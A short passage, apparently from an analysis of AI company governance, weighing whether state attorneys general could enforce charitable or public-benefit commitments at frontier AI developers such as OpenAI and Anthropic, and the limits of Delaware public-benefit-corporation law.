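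An attorney general could repeat the whole method only if another frontier developer were controlled by a charity and needed approval for a deal. Few founders are likely to choose that structure after watching OpenAI negotiate its way out of part of it. Anthropic could voluntarily give an attorney general the right to enforce its trust, but it has little reason to. Delaware's legislature could go further and pass a law letting the attorney general enforce every PBC's stated benefit under section 367, but companies that disliked the law could leave for another state, as SpaceX did.
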